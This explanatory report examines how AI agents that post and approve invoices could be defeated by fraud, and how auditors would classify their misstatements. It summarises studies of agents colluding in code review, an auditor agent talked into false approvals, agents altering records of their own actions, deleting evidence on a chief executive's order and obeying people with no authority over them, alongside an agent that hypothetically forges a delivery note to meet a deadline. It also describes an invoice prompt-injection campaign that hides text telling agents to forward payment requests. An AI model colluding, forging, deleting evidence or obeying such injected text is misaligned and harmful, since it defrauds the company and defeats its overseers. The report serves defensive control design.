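In the earlier calculation, a clerk wanted to put through false invoices totalling 50,000 and faced a penalty of 200,000 if caught. Suppose an agent faces the same choice and values the proceeds as the clerk would, but gives the penalty no weight.

expected value alone = 0.9 × 50,000 − 0.1 × 0 = +45,000

With a split, the agent would expect to gain 12,000, like the clerk who faced no penalty in the earlier example.

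| Penalty that influences the decision | Expected value alone | Expected value with a split | Chance of success alone | Chance of success with a split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | +25,000 | −92,000 | 90% | 48% |
| None | +45,000 | +12,000 | 90% | 48% |

With no penalty, splitting the duties doesn't deter the fraud, but it cuts the chance of success from 90% to 48%. Raising the chance of detection wouldn't deter this agent either, unless detection were certain, because the agent loses nothing by failing.

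However, even a weak response to penalties might be enough when duties are split. The penalty would have to be at least 450,000 to make the fraud unprofitable for someone acting alone. Splitting the duties lowers that threshold to about 23,000, because the fraud is much more likely to fail and the proceeds are smaller. An agent that gave the 200,000 penalty only an eighth of its full weight would still expect to lose by attempting the fraud.

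An agent that ignores penalties can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 48% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 86% of the time. A company can prevent repeated attempts by suspending the agent's account after a rejected or suspicious invoice until a person has investigated. Suspension punishes an employee as well as blocking further attempts, and the block still works on an agent that does not care about punishment.

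### From market games to invoices

Penalties were easy for agents to respond to in the market games because they reduced the profits or sales the agents were trying to increase. An accounts agent normally has no profits to lose, so its company would have to create a score and tell the agent to maximise it. If the company deducted points for every false invoice it discovered, the agent could protect its score by submitting fewer false invoices or by hiding them better.

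The effect of penalties also depends on timing and memory. The firms in the Cournot game (a market in which firms compete by choosing quantities) saw the results of up to 30 previous rounds and received their first sanctions after about five. An accounts agent may start each invoice with no memory of the last one, and the company may not discover a fraud until it reconciles the accounts a month later. Frauds are also rare, so an agent would get few chances to learn from being caught.

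The finding that written rules fail may generalize better. Neither the ban on collusion nor the instruction to be honest reliably stopped agents from doing what their objective favoured. A rule against false invoices is likely to work better in ordinary invoice processing, where it doesn't conflict with the agent's objective, than when the agent has a deadline it can meet only by forging a document.

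Both games used models well behind the best available in late 2026. Wang's experiment used newer models and a task much closer to invoice approval, but its agents had no tools and made judgements about a single fictional client. They also read about the inducement but could not receive it. None of the three experiments both put an agent in charge of real payments and varied what would happen to it after a fraud.

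## What collusion requires when both parties are AI agents

Splitting duties can block a fraud even if it deters no one, but only if the second party might refuse to take part. The earlier fraud calculation used a guess of 40% for the chance that a human approver would report a dishonest clerk. That chance could be much lower or much higher when both parties are AI agents.

### What makes collusion costly for people

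A dishonest clerk has to find a willing colleague, trust that colleague to keep quiet, give up part of the money and risk being reported. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, list similar conditions for cartels, groups of firms that secretly fix prices or divide up customers. Cartels work best when a few firms deal with each other repeatedly, can see what the others are doing and can punish a firm that breaks the agreement. Even then, a firm can gain by betraying the others. MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros by telling the European Commission about its cartel with other truck manufacturers.

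An initiating agent doesn't have to find a partner, because the company's workflow sends every invoice to the approving agent. Keeping agents apart may not stop them from cooperating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, August 2026), written for the AI evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have worked in isolation cooperated, without being asked, in an attack on the company Hugging Face or in related cheating. They did so partly from an inclination to help their peers, and some altered records of their own actions.

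Trust also matters less, because an approving agent can approve an invoice without promising anything. If both agents run on the same model, the approving agent may well accept the same excuse the initiating agent did.

An approving agent also has no use for a share of the money, although the calculation assumed that the approver would want half. If one person directs both agents, that person can keep all of it.

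The risk of a report is the cost most likely to carry over from people to agents, although it varies greatly between models.

### The fraud calculation without a refusal

For a fraud that needs two parties,

chance of success = (1 − chance of refusal or report) × (1 − chance of later detection)

With the earlier figures, this is 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%. If the approver never refuses or reports, it becomes 1 × 0.8 = 80%.

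At those odds, the earlier penalty would still deter a clerk, even if the approver were compliant. An agent that ignored penalties would expect to gain 20,000.

The 20% chance of detection may also be too high for agents. It was double the chance for a clerk acting alone because human partners may expose each other. If two agents never do, their chance of success rises to 90%, the same as with no split of duties.

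### Agents working towards the same target

Suppose the box manufacturer scores both of its agents on how many invoices they clear each week. The approving agent then scores higher by accepting invoices, so the initiating agent doesn't have to offer it anything.

Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested a similar incentive. Two agents repeatedly checked pieces of computer code, then accepted or rejected each other's work. The rule allowed an agent to accept only on the basis of its partner's complete log. But the agents could send only short messages and the logs never fitted, so the only way to obey was to reject. The agents earned points for judging the work correctly, which usually meant accepting it. Cahyono counted a round as collusive if both agents accepted anyway. Once a pair had done this twice, the experiment continued from that point under different conditions:

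| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and the agents know | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward continues, with a penalty and an audit warning | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of rounds in which both agents accepted unverified work. Pairs that never received a reward never did this, so the agents needed the reward to start colluding. Once they had started, their memory of earlier rounds kept the collusion going without it. Deleting only part of that memory, such as past messages, ended the collusion in one of nine tests.

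Replacing one agent did not reliably stop the collusion. If the reward had stopped, the replacement always rejected its partner's work, but the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts. If the reward continued, the replacement often learned to accept unverified work too. Even when the replacement was a different model, collusion returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs.

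These agents were ignoring a rule that nobody could follow, not stealing. When Cahyono let them send complete logs, they accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of faulty work. But a neglected check may be all that a fraud requires. If an approving agent has stopped asking for delivery notes because they rarely arrive on time, it may approve an invoice for boxes that never existed.

A shared objective seems to matter more than a private way to communicate. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave two members of a team a secret channel in simulated workplace tasks. The pair gained some advantage over the rest of the team with 11 of 19 models, but about half of the 19 would have shown an advantage by chance. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, it gained an advantage with 15 of the 19. Some agents wrote messages planning to collude and then acted normally,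 so a suspicious message does not prove that agents colluded.

### The same result without an agreement

Agents can also defeat a control without agreeing to anything. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a company in which five customer-service agents could each pay compensation up to a limit. The company capped the total for each customer, but the agents' combined payments exceeded that cap in 47 of 60 runs. Under stronger pressure to perform, the agents paid out more and checked earlier payments to the customer less often. Similarly, several agents in accounts payable might each approve a small part of an order that would need a manager's signature as a whole.

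The writer Rohit Krishnan describes a subtler case in *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*. Five agents, including a finance controller, dealt with a customer's service outage. Each described the cause in terms of its own job and left out a little more, until the company's records no longer mentioned it. The outage lasted long enough to entitle the customer to a credit, but the agents had stopped the clock that would have triggered one. None proposed a cover-up, and a single agent handling the same scenario did not make the mistake.

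Krishnan tried several scenarios before finding one that produced this drift, so the experiment shows that the drift can happen but not how often. When a scenario seemed to invite lying, the models stayed cautious.

No agent in either experiment made an improper offer that another could report. The same is true of the simulated firms that divided a market without communicating, and of two copies of a model that misread the same invoice. To catch such cases, a company has to check the combined result, for instance with software that adds up all payments to a customer before releasing the next one. After Ma and colleagues used AI agents to diagnose the compensation problem and repair the workflow, none of 20 new runs exceeded the cap.

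### An approver that is talked round

An approving agent may notice a problem but drop its objection when the initiating agent explains itself. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Krishnan, 2026) tested this in May 2026 with 150 cases about purchasing, exceptions to access rules and disclosures about AI models. In each case, some evidence supported the decision, but not enough to satisfy the policy. One agent prepared the decision, and a second agent audited it and gave an initial verdict. In most cases, the first agent could then reply before the auditor gave its final verdict.

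In the 25 cases without a reply, the auditor never gave a false approval. When the audited agent could reply, it persuaded the auditor to give a false approval in about 12% of cases. In those cases, the auditor objected at first and then approved without new evidence. Reminding the auditor to stay independent and not to accept confidence or a polished explanation in place of evidence reduced the rate to 4%.

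In one example, an AI model had performed poorly for some small-business customers, and the auditor pointed out that the evidence didn't show whether this mattered. The audited agent agreed but argued that the company could approve the model, disclose the weakness and do more tests later. When such arguments worked, the auditor gave its approval and kept its objection only as a caveat.

The samples are small. At most 125 cases included a reply, so the percentages reflect at most about 15 persuaded approvals. If the true rate without a reply were also 12%, a sample of 25 cases would still contain no false approvals about 4% of the time. The cases were also borderline by design, and some people might have approved a few of them with conditions. After the reminder, all the remaining failures concerned disclosures about AI models, where the policy left room for interpretation. There is less room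 for interpretation when an invoice bills for boxes that never arrived, although an agent could still argue that the delivery note is late.

An approver may also accept a false claim because of who makes it. In another experiment by Ma and colleagues, AI reviewers investigated an incident that the company had caused. The reviewers repeated a false claim blaming a supplier in 1.7% of their official reports when it came from an intern, and in 20.0% when it came from a vice-president with power over the reviewer. They also opened fewer of the evidence records when the vice-president made the claim. A smaller test suggested that the power mattered and the title did not, but the difference could have been due to chance. An initiating agent that writes on behalf of the finance director might similarly influence an approving agent.

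Krishnan suggests that an auditor that objects to missing evidence should approve only once the evidence arrives or the auditor explains why it is no longer needed. He admits that this rule could exclude sound reasoning based on facts already in the file. This should be less of a problem for invoices, because the missing evidence is usually a document. The box manufacturer could let the initiating agent answer an objection by attaching a delivery note but not by writing an explanation.

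### Agents that refuse and report

Some agents are much more likely than the approver in the fraud calculation to report misconduct. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) gave teams of agents programming tasks with a faulty test, so an agent could pass every test only by cheating. In some teams, a teammate controlled by the researchers announced that it had cheated and that everyone did.

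DeepSeek V4 Pro's cheating rate rose from 78% with a silent teammate to 98% after this message. It fell to 45% when the teammate instead said that it had reported the faulty test. The two Claude models never cheated, and they usually told the user about the cheating teammate:

| Model | Reports that mentioned the teammate's cheating |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90–97% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87% |
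| Five models from other developers | 0–20% |

One of those five, GPT-5.6 Sol, always finished without reading the message, so it had nothing to report.

If an approving agent reported 90% of improper approaches, the chance of success in the fraud calculation would be 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. If it reported only 20%, the chance would be 64%. The choice of model could therefore matter more than whether the approver is a person or an agent. But the teammate in this experiment confessed to something it had already done, and agents might respond differently to a request for help.

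Agents also vary in how they respond to a direct order. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a simulated chief executive told agents to delete evidence of fraud and violence. Some refused and urged reporting the crimes to the authorities. Others discussed the crimes in their reasoning and then deleted the messages.

The wording of a request can also affect whether an agent colludes. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents sometimes accepted tools for secret cooperation even while acknowledging that the tools were unfair. An agent that refused a tool described as unfair might accept the same tool without that description. A company that tests its approving agent only with obvious bribes may therefore overestimate how often the agent would refuse a fraudulent request that sounds routine.

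A company can also record everything its agents send each other, whereas two clerks can collude in a conversation that nobody records. Idowu and colleagues recommend logging agents' messages, actions and changes to memory. In tests by Nakamura and colleagues, auditing the secret channel significantly reduced collusion.

Merely warning agents that someone is watching may do less. In the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, telling agents that a human auditor read the team chat did not clearly increase reporting. But it raised the share of agents that discussed their tasks in the chat, against instructions, from 3.2% to 6.3%. Many of those posts pointed out the faulty test, and some addressed the team leader, so agents may have used the chat to reach someone who could help.

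Logs have limits too. Agents should not be able to edit them, and someone has to read them. Even someone who reads the complete log might miss messages that language models can hide in ordinary-looking text.

### Applying measures against human collusion

Idowu and colleagues sort the measures that people use against collusion into five groups and suggest a version of each for AI agents:

| Measure for people | Version for agents | Problem |
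|---|---|---|
| Fines and bans | Deduct points, remove tools or suspend the agent | It may be unclear which agent was responsible |
| Leniency for the first to confess | Spare the first agent that reports the collusion | An agent may collude without representing it as collusion, or make false reports |
| Monitoring and audits | Log messages and actions, and audit at random | Agents with similar training may act alike without coordinating |
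| Rules that make collusion harder | Restrict messages, hide other agents' choices and mix different models | Restrictions also hinder legitimate cooperation |
| Oversight and staff rotation | Separate the overseers from the operators, and rotate models and partners | People cannot review millions of interactions |

Attribution matters for repair as well as punishment, since a company that finds a false invoice needs to know which agent to fix. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, recommend giving every running copy of an agent its own identity and linking it to a named person. The company can then tell whether the initiating agent or an otherwise identical approving agent took a particular step. But sometimes no single step causes the harm, as when five agents each make a permitted payment. For such cases, the company can decide in advance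 who is accountable for the whole process.

Agents can also change identity more easily than people can. A developer can copy an agent, alter it slightly or restart it with almost no effort, so an agent with a bad record can return as a new version with a clean one. Idowu and colleagues point out that this weakens any threat of future punishment. The problem is bigger on a marketplace open to outside developers than in one company's accounts department, where the company controls both agents' accounts.

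An agent's changeable identity can help the box manufacturer, because the company can reset both agents but cannot erase a clerk's memory of a corrupt arrangement. Resetting both agents ended the collusion in every pair that Cahyono tested. Rotating one agent or mixing models seems less dependable while the reward for accepting remains. The company would do better to stop scoring its approving agent on volume and start both agents with a fresh memory for each batch. The agents would also forget useful facts, such as a supplier's habit of delivering one order in two parts, but the company could keep these facts in a file that a person reviews.

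## Frauds by people who instruct, configure or deceive the agents

Resetting two agents can end a corrupt arrangement between them, but it doesn't stop the people around them from committing fraud. The box manufacturer's purchasing manager may have debts, its system administrator may feel underpaid, and anyone with an email account can send the company an invoice. Once agents do the clerk's and the approver's jobs, the three conditions of the fraud triangle no longer have to occur together in either job. Someone else can have the pressure and the excuse, while the agents' permissions provide the opportunity.

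### An employee who misleads both agents

Suppose the purchasing manager wants the company to pay a friend's firm for boxes that will never arrive. The manager raises a purchase order, uploads a forged delivery note, and adds a line to the supplier notes that both agents consult, claiming that the firm delivers straight to customers and so the warehouse has no record of the boxes.

The initiating agent sees an invoice that matches the order and the delivery note, and posts it. The approving agent sees the same three documents, finds no warehouse count, reads the explanation for its absence and approves the payment. Neither agent has broken a rule or noticed anything to report.

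In Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud*, the forensic accountant Emily Chee recalls that an employee who wanted to doctor a receipt once had to know how to use Photoshop. Now a fraudster can use a language model to produce a long trail of documents for a "ghost vendor", a supplier that exists only on paper. An approving agent that mainly checks whether a file is complete might pass such a supplier more readily than a genuine one with untidy paperwork.

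The manager could also tell the agents what to do. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models by having them recommend a supplier of toner cartridges. An environmental regulation covered purchases above $1,000, and certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. When the prompt included a manager's blanket permission to choose any supplier, compliance fell to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and penalty.

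Deadlines lowered compliance even more. When the fine was small and unlikely and an employee said the order was urgent, no model chose a certified supplier more than 9% of the time. With an added instruction to obey the law whatever users asked, only one of the twelve models returned to full compliance.

These tests used a prompt that mentioned the regulation without ordering the agent to comply, and most of the models were much weaker than the best available. Buying uncertified toner is a much less serious breach than paying an invoice when nothing was supplied. But accounts departments routinely receive urgent invoices with a manager's note attached, so a dishonest manager would not need an unusual story.

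Some agents follow instructions from people with no authority over them. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), people who did not own the agents asked them to run commands, transfer data and retrieve private emails. The agents complied with most of the requests, disclosing 124 email records, and refused only tasks that looked overtly suspicious.

### An administrator who changes the rules

An administrator can commit fraud by changing a limit that the agents apply, without handling any invoices. Suppose both agents accept prices up to 2% above the purchase order, and an administrator with a stake in a supplier raises the limit to 15%. The supplier then overcharges by 12%, or 4,800 on a monthly order of 40,000. The initiating agent posts the invoice because the price is within the new limit, and the approving agent applies the same limit and approves it.

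The administrator could instead replace a supplier's bank details with their own. If both agents look up the account in the vendor record, both will confirm the wrong one.

According to *Modernizing Segregation of Duties*, by the accounting firm BDO, the power to configure workflows, change approval paths, alter tolerances or build bots can create the same kind of weakness as a traditional access conflict. COSO's guidance on generative AI likewise separates configuration from review.

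An auditor can compare a tolerance with last month's figure, but changes to a prompt are harder to judge because a small edit can have a large effect. In the test by Okamoto and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified supplier every time when told that the regulation required one. The rate fell to 34% when the model was also told that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Compliance by Grok and DeepSeek models fell sharply when "expects" became "recommends". An administrator could make edits like these and defend each one as a clarification.

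### An outsider whose invoice both agents read

An outsider can send a forged invoice in a real supplier's name, or plant a prompt injection, which is text that an agent reads and follows as an instruction. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) explains that a prompt injection can arrive in an email, a PDF or a calendar invitation.

In October 2026, the email security company Sublime Security reported an invoice fraud campaign aimed at AI agents as well as people. According to *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026), the messages usually went to financial controllers and appeared to come from the target's own founder or chief executive. They included invoices for about $88,000 from a supposed cybersecurity company, a fake email thread that made the request look established, and an offer of a 10% discount that was about to expire.

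The messages also contained text, hidden from human readers, that instructed any agent reading the email to forward it with the invoice to an accounts payable address at the company. Forwarding the invoice could be enough to start the company's normal payment process, without the agent making a payment itself.

Sublime tested the message on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some recognised the attack and recommended reporting it. Trent does not report that any company paid, and describes this kind of attack as experimental.

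Other reports from 2026 also describe attempts rather than confirmed losses. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found emails designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) searched emails for prompt injections and instead found finance-themed phishing that used invisible characters to get past filters rather than to manipulate an agent.

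It can also be hard to tell whether a fraudster used AI. Rumbi Petrozzello, a board member interviewed by the Journal of Accountancy, received a payment request that seemed to come from the company's chief executive. It included a convincing exchange with the CFO and accurate details about the business, but nobody could determine how the sender had written it.

Instructions hidden in an invoice can affect both agents if the company passes the original invoice from one to the other. The company could instead send the approving agent only the supplier number, order number, amount and the warehouse's own count, using fields that accept only numbers and so can't carry hidden instructions.

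However, withholding the invoice from the approving agent to prevent fraud also makes honest mistakes harder to catch, because the approving agent can't tell if the initiating agent misread it. One solution is for another agent, with no power to approve anything, to read the invoice again. Ordinary software can then compare the two sets of figures.

### Back to a fraud by one person

In the earlier fraud calculation, a clerk acting alone expected to gain 25,000, but one who needed a human approver expected to lose 92,000, mostly because the approver might report the clerk.

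A purchasing manager who can mislead both agents needs no accomplice, so the manager keeps all the money, asks nobody to break a rule and has no partner who might confess. With the same figures, the fraud again has a 90% chance of success and an expected gain of 25,000, as if the company had never split the duties. Yet the access log correctly records that one account posted the invoice and a different one approved it.

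Often the manager will control only some of what the approving agent sees. Let s be the chance that the same lie misleads both agents. If it doesn't, the approving agent has evidence that the manager can't alter, but may still miss the fraud with probability m. Then

chance of approval = s + (1 − s) × m

This is the shared-cause formula for honest mistakes, except that here someone creates the shared cause on purpose. The table uses an assumed m of 20% and keeps the other figures from the clerk's solo fraud.

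| Chance that one lie misleads both agents (s) | Chance of success | Expected value if every rejection brings the full penalty | Expected value if a rejection passes for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | +25,000 | +25,000 |
| 50% | 54% | −65,000 | +15,000 |
| 0% | 18% | −155,000 | +5,000 |

Independent evidence blocks most of these frauds, but, as with the clerk, it deters the manager only if someone investigates the rejected invoices.

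The manager can also choose where to cheat, and will look for a supplier whose deliveries nobody counts. Honest mistakes happen on all sorts of invoices, so frauds may be more likely than honest errors to mislead both agents.

A company can miss problems of this kind even if it reviews access carefully. *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) describes a technology company whose agents each worked in a separate system. No agent had conflicting access, and the company passed every access review. After nine months, an internal audit found 87 deals on which the company had paid more in commission than it earned. This example involved no fraud, but a dishonest person could exploit the same gap.

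### Whether people cheat more through a machine

People may also behave less honestly when an agent does the work. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) asked 597 people in the United States to report ten die rolls shown on a screen. They earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two, and so on.

Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others instructed a simple program to report them, either by writing a rule for each number, choosing example data to train the program, or setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second study, with 801 people, made delegation optional and produced very similar results.

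| How participants reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote rules for a program | About 75% |
| Chose training data | About 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | About 15% |

How the researchers counted cheating may explain part of the last result. They counted any setting short of maximum accuracy as at least partial cheating, though some people may have seen a middle setting as a harmless compromise. But between a third and a half cheated as much as possible, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

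In accounts payable, a target such as the Friday deadline is like the dial, because a manager who sets it can get a forged delivery note without asking for one.

Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language for a human and for an AI model. In the die-roll task, 390 people asked the AI for about as much cheating as they asked of the human. They then ran a tax game with 695 people, in which participants reported their earnings and a 35% tax went to the Red Cross. On average, participants intended the AI to declare 82.9% of their income and the human to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

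A bigger difference appeared when the humans and the models carried out the instructions. The human agents, 975 in the die-roll task and 869 in the tax game, gave up money if they refused to cheat, but most still did not comply fully. Max Planck Institute for Human Development gives these figures for instructions that asked for as much cheating as possible:

| Task | Humans who complied fully | GPT-4 |
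|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Tax game | 26% | 61% |

In another die-roll test, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98% of such requests, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. The models still usually cheated when the researchers added a reminder about honesty. Only an explicit ban on misreporting, placed after the user's instructions, stopped them from cheating in most cases. A dishonest manager would not add such a ban, so the company's software would have to attach it to every task.

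The humans also refused more often than the approver in the fraud calculation, who had a 60% chance of agreeing. But they were strangers working for small bonuses, and a clerk may find it harder to refuse their own manager. The experiments did not test collusion, and they used models from 2023 and 2024.

Later experiments suggest that compliance now depends heavily on the model. *I must delete the evidence* tested 16 models in January 2026, with ten runs each. Twelve followed the chief executive's order to delete evidence in at least half of their runs. The other four, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, never did. One of them, GPT-5.2, tried to get help for the injured whistleblower in every run. All the runs used the same violent scenario, and the violence may have made the models more likely to refuse than they would be with a routine false invoice.

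An agent can only refuse a fraud it recognises. A purchasing manager who forges a delivery note doesn't ask either agent to cheat, so even a model that always refuses dishonest instructions might approve the payment.

### Deterring the people around the agents

A company can still deter employees and administrators because they have jobs and reputations to lose. This works only if they expect that an investigator could trace a fraud to them and that they could not blame the software.

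Köbis and colleagues suggest that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people, so these frauds may be easier to trace than collusion between people. In the procurement experiment, the agents mentioned the regulation in their written reasoning in 96% of 6,743 violations. Someone reading that reasoning would usually see that an agent had set a rule aside, and perhaps at whose request. Depending on the model, 1.6% to 7.4% of violations left no such trace, and the most compliant models were not always the most open about their violations.

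Reading an agent's reasoning is less useful if a forged document misled the agent, because the reasoning will look sound. In those cases, the company needs a record of who supplied each document and who edited each reference file.

Vague targets make it easier for a manager to deny responsibility. In *Tempted to cheat?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, study co-author Zoe Rahwan says people have a moral compass but delegating to AI makes it easier to ignore. The study recommends avoiding designs that let people claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret their instructions. A company could require managers who want an exception to sign a request naming the supplier, the amount and the reason, so that a dishonest manager would have to put a specific lie in writing.

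The company can require a second person to approve every change an administrator makes to a prompt, tolerance or vendor record. An administrator who wants to cheat would again need a human partner, who might report the request. If the box manufacturer makes 300 such changes a year, checking them all would take far less time than checking 10,000 invoices. But the approver has to understand what the changes do, or the administrator can pass off a harmful edit as routine maintenance.

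Outsiders are harder to deter because the company may never learn who they are, so blocking their attempts matters more. Trent recommends treating the contents of incoming email as data and never as instructions, limiting what agents can do with their tools, and keeping changes to bank details under human control. Before accepting new details, an employee can phone the supplier on a number the company already had. The Journal of Accountancy also suggests searching the vendor file for suppliers that share a bank account.

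### Is this just access control?

Someone could object that these are ordinary access-control problems with new names. Companies worried about administrators and forged invoices before they had AI agents, and restricting who can edit a prompt is much like restricting who can edit a vendor record. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that giving one AI access to email, purchasing, accounting and payments can collapse decades of financial controls into one identity. Separate accounts with limited permissions would address that problem.

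The objection is largely right about administrators. Their fraud depends on having too much power over the system, and a company can remove or divide some of that power. The main difference with AI is that the list of sensitive permissions has to include access to prompts and reference files, which an access review may treat as ordinary documents.

Access control works less well for the other two routes. The purchasing manager has to supply orders and delivery information to do the job, and access controls can't verify whether a delivery note is true. An outsider who sends a prompt injection needs no account, because the agent uses its own legitimate permissions to do what the outsider wants.

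Two human approvers could also believe the same forged document, but one of them might remember that the warehouse was closed that day, and the purchasing manager can't edit that memory. Two agents may have only the information in their prompts and files, so one edit there can mislead both on every invoice from a supplier.

A company therefore needs to know both what each agent's account can do and who can influence each agent's decision. For each type of payment, it could list the evidence each agent uses and everyone who can change that evidence. At the box manufacturer, the purchasing manager's name would appear beside the order, the delivery note and the supplier notes for both agents. If the approving agent also required a count entered by the warehouse, and the manager could not write an exception to that requirement, the manager would also need someone in the warehouse to enter a false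 count. This change would not alter either agent's permission to post or approve invoices.

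## How auditors classify an agent's misstatement and test each purpose

When a false entry gets past both agents, the company's external auditor must decide whether to treat it as an error or a possible fraud. That decision affects whom the auditor questions, which evidence the auditor still trusts and whom the auditor tells about the problem. Auditors distinguish error from fraud by intent, which works if a person caused the false entry but is awkward to apply if an agent forged a document without being asked to.

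### Which rules apply

The revised ISA 240 has a start date of 15 December 2026, so it will first apply to companies with calendar financial years in the audit of 2027. When it announced the standard, IAASB (2025) highlighted a new section on responding to identified or suspected fraud. Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) has revised its own version, *ISA (UK) 240*, with the same start date.

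The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants approved a new fraud standard, SAS 151, in August 2026, according to *AICPA Auditing Board OKs New Standard Clarifying Auditors’ Role in Detecting Fraud* (Bramwell, 2026). Auditors of US public companies instead follow the PCAOB's AS 2401. The PCAOB's *Consideration of Fraud in Financial Statement Audit* describes a project to consider whether to revise that standard.

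These standards deal with material misstatements, meaning ones large or important enough to influence people who rely on the accounts. A single false invoice for boxes would rarely be material, but an agent can repeat a mistake thousands of times, and together the errors could be.

The IAASB and PCAOB definitions give the same answer unless the agent acts on its own:

| False entry | IAASB | PCAOB |
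|---|---|---|
| The agent makes up a delivery charge | Error | Error |
| The finance director tells the agent to leave out some bills | Fraud by the director | Fraud by the director |
| The agent forges a delivery note to meet a deadline | Unclear, because only individuals commit fraud | Unclear, because an agent may not be able to act intentionally |

### A charge the agent made up

Suppose the box manufacturer's initiating agent posts a delivery charge of 200 that isn't on the supplier's invoice. Language models sometimes produce plausible but false details, known as hallucinations. Nobody meant to deceive anyone, so the charge is an error.

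Under the PCAOB's *AS 2810*, the auditor then adds the misstatement to a running list, unless it is clearly trivial, and tells managers so that they can correct it. The auditor also estimates the total misstatement, including any in unexamined invoices. If a random sample of 100 invoices out of 10,000 contains three invented charges of 200 each, the misstatement in the sample is 600 and the estimate for all the invoices is 60,000.

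The auditor must not assume that an agent's error is isolated. A clerk might make a mistake because they were tired one afternoon, but a model that read all 10,000 invoices may have made the same mistake on many of them. If three misread invoices share a layout, the auditor can search for every other invoice with that layout.

A person can also use an agent's unintentional errors to bias the accounts. Suppose the errors increase profit as often as they reduce it, and the finance director chooses to correct only those that reduce it. The PCAOB lists this kind of selective correction as a form of management bias.

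### An entry someone told the agent to make

Suppose the finance director is about to miss the annual profit target and tells the initiating agent to hold December's supplier bills until January, which understates the year's expenses. The director intends to deceive and gains from it, so the misstatement is fraud under either definition, whether or not the agent understood the purpose. The PCAOB observes that managers can direct employees to carry out a fraud, and here an agent takes the employee's place.

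The IAASB counts strangers who try to break into a company's systems among the third parties who may commit fraud. Someone who sends an invoice with hidden instructions would seem to qualify, even if the auditor never identifies them.

Suspected fraud leads to a much wider response than an error. Under the IAASB's standard, the auditor normally takes questions to someone at least one level above those who seem involved, which in this case means the chief executive or the board. The auditor also reconsiders the director's statements on other matters, looks for signs of collusion and considers whether earlier years' accounts are affected. Even a small misstatement can be material if a senior manager is responsible for it.

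An agent can make it harder to find the person responsible. The IAASB warns that when software transfers information automatically, there may be little or no visible evidence that someone interfered. The PCAOB says fraudulent entries often have little explanation or come from people who don't usually make entries, but an agent can make both signs less useful. If it posts every bill, the director's entry looks like all the others, and it can write a fluent explanation for each one.

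The auditor therefore needs a record of the instruction and who gave it. Even that record may not show whether the misstatement was fraud or error, because a director who sincerely believed that December's bills belonged in January could have typed the same words.

### An entry the agent falsified on its own

The hardest case is the delivery note that the initiating agent forges to meet its Friday deadline, without any person telling it to.

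The PCAOB defines fraud as an intentional act that causes a material misstatement and does not limit who can commit it. This definition could cover an agent, if an agent can act intentionally. But the PCAOB describes the conditions for fraud in terms of managers and employees.

The IAASB defines fraud more narrowly. It requires an act by "one or more individuals" among managers, directors, employees or third parties, and software does not naturally fit that description. The forgery is also hard to call an error, because the IAASB reserves that term for unintentional actions, and writing a delivery note to get an invoice through looks intentional. The IAASB's definitions therefore leave no category for an intentional act by something other than a person.

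It is better to classify the forgery by looking first at the people involved. Auditors who start with the agent may disagree. One who regards it as a tool would probably call the forgery an error, since no person intended it, while another might read the agent's written reasoning, find that it planned the forgery, and call it fraud. If the manager who set the deadline knew that the agent was forging notes and let it continue, the manager's intent makes the forgery fraud. In its guidance, the IAASB also treats AI mainly as a risk that people may exploit. It says that using AI to calculate and initiate entries may make a company more susceptible to management bias and other fraud risks, and suggests that auditors consider bringing in IT or forensic experts.

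The auditor can respond to a misstatement without deciding whether an agent has intentions. The PCAOB acknowledges that an audit is not designed to determine intent. Under *AS 2810*, the auditor has to gather more evidence if a misstatement "is or might be intentional" and its effect could be material or is hard to determine. The IAASB requires auditors to investigate further whenever they believe a document may not be authentic.

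The auditor has to search differently when the agent has changed the evidence. An invented delivery charge conflicts with the supplier's invoice, so comparing the two exposes it, but a forged delivery note agrees with the invoice. An auditor who treated the forgery as an ordinary error and compared another 1,000 invoices with their delivery notes might find no more forgeries, however many there were. To find them, the auditor would need the warehouse's own counts or a list of every delivery note the agent's account created. It is therefore safer to treat a forgery as suspected fraud until the auditor has ruled out a person's involvement.

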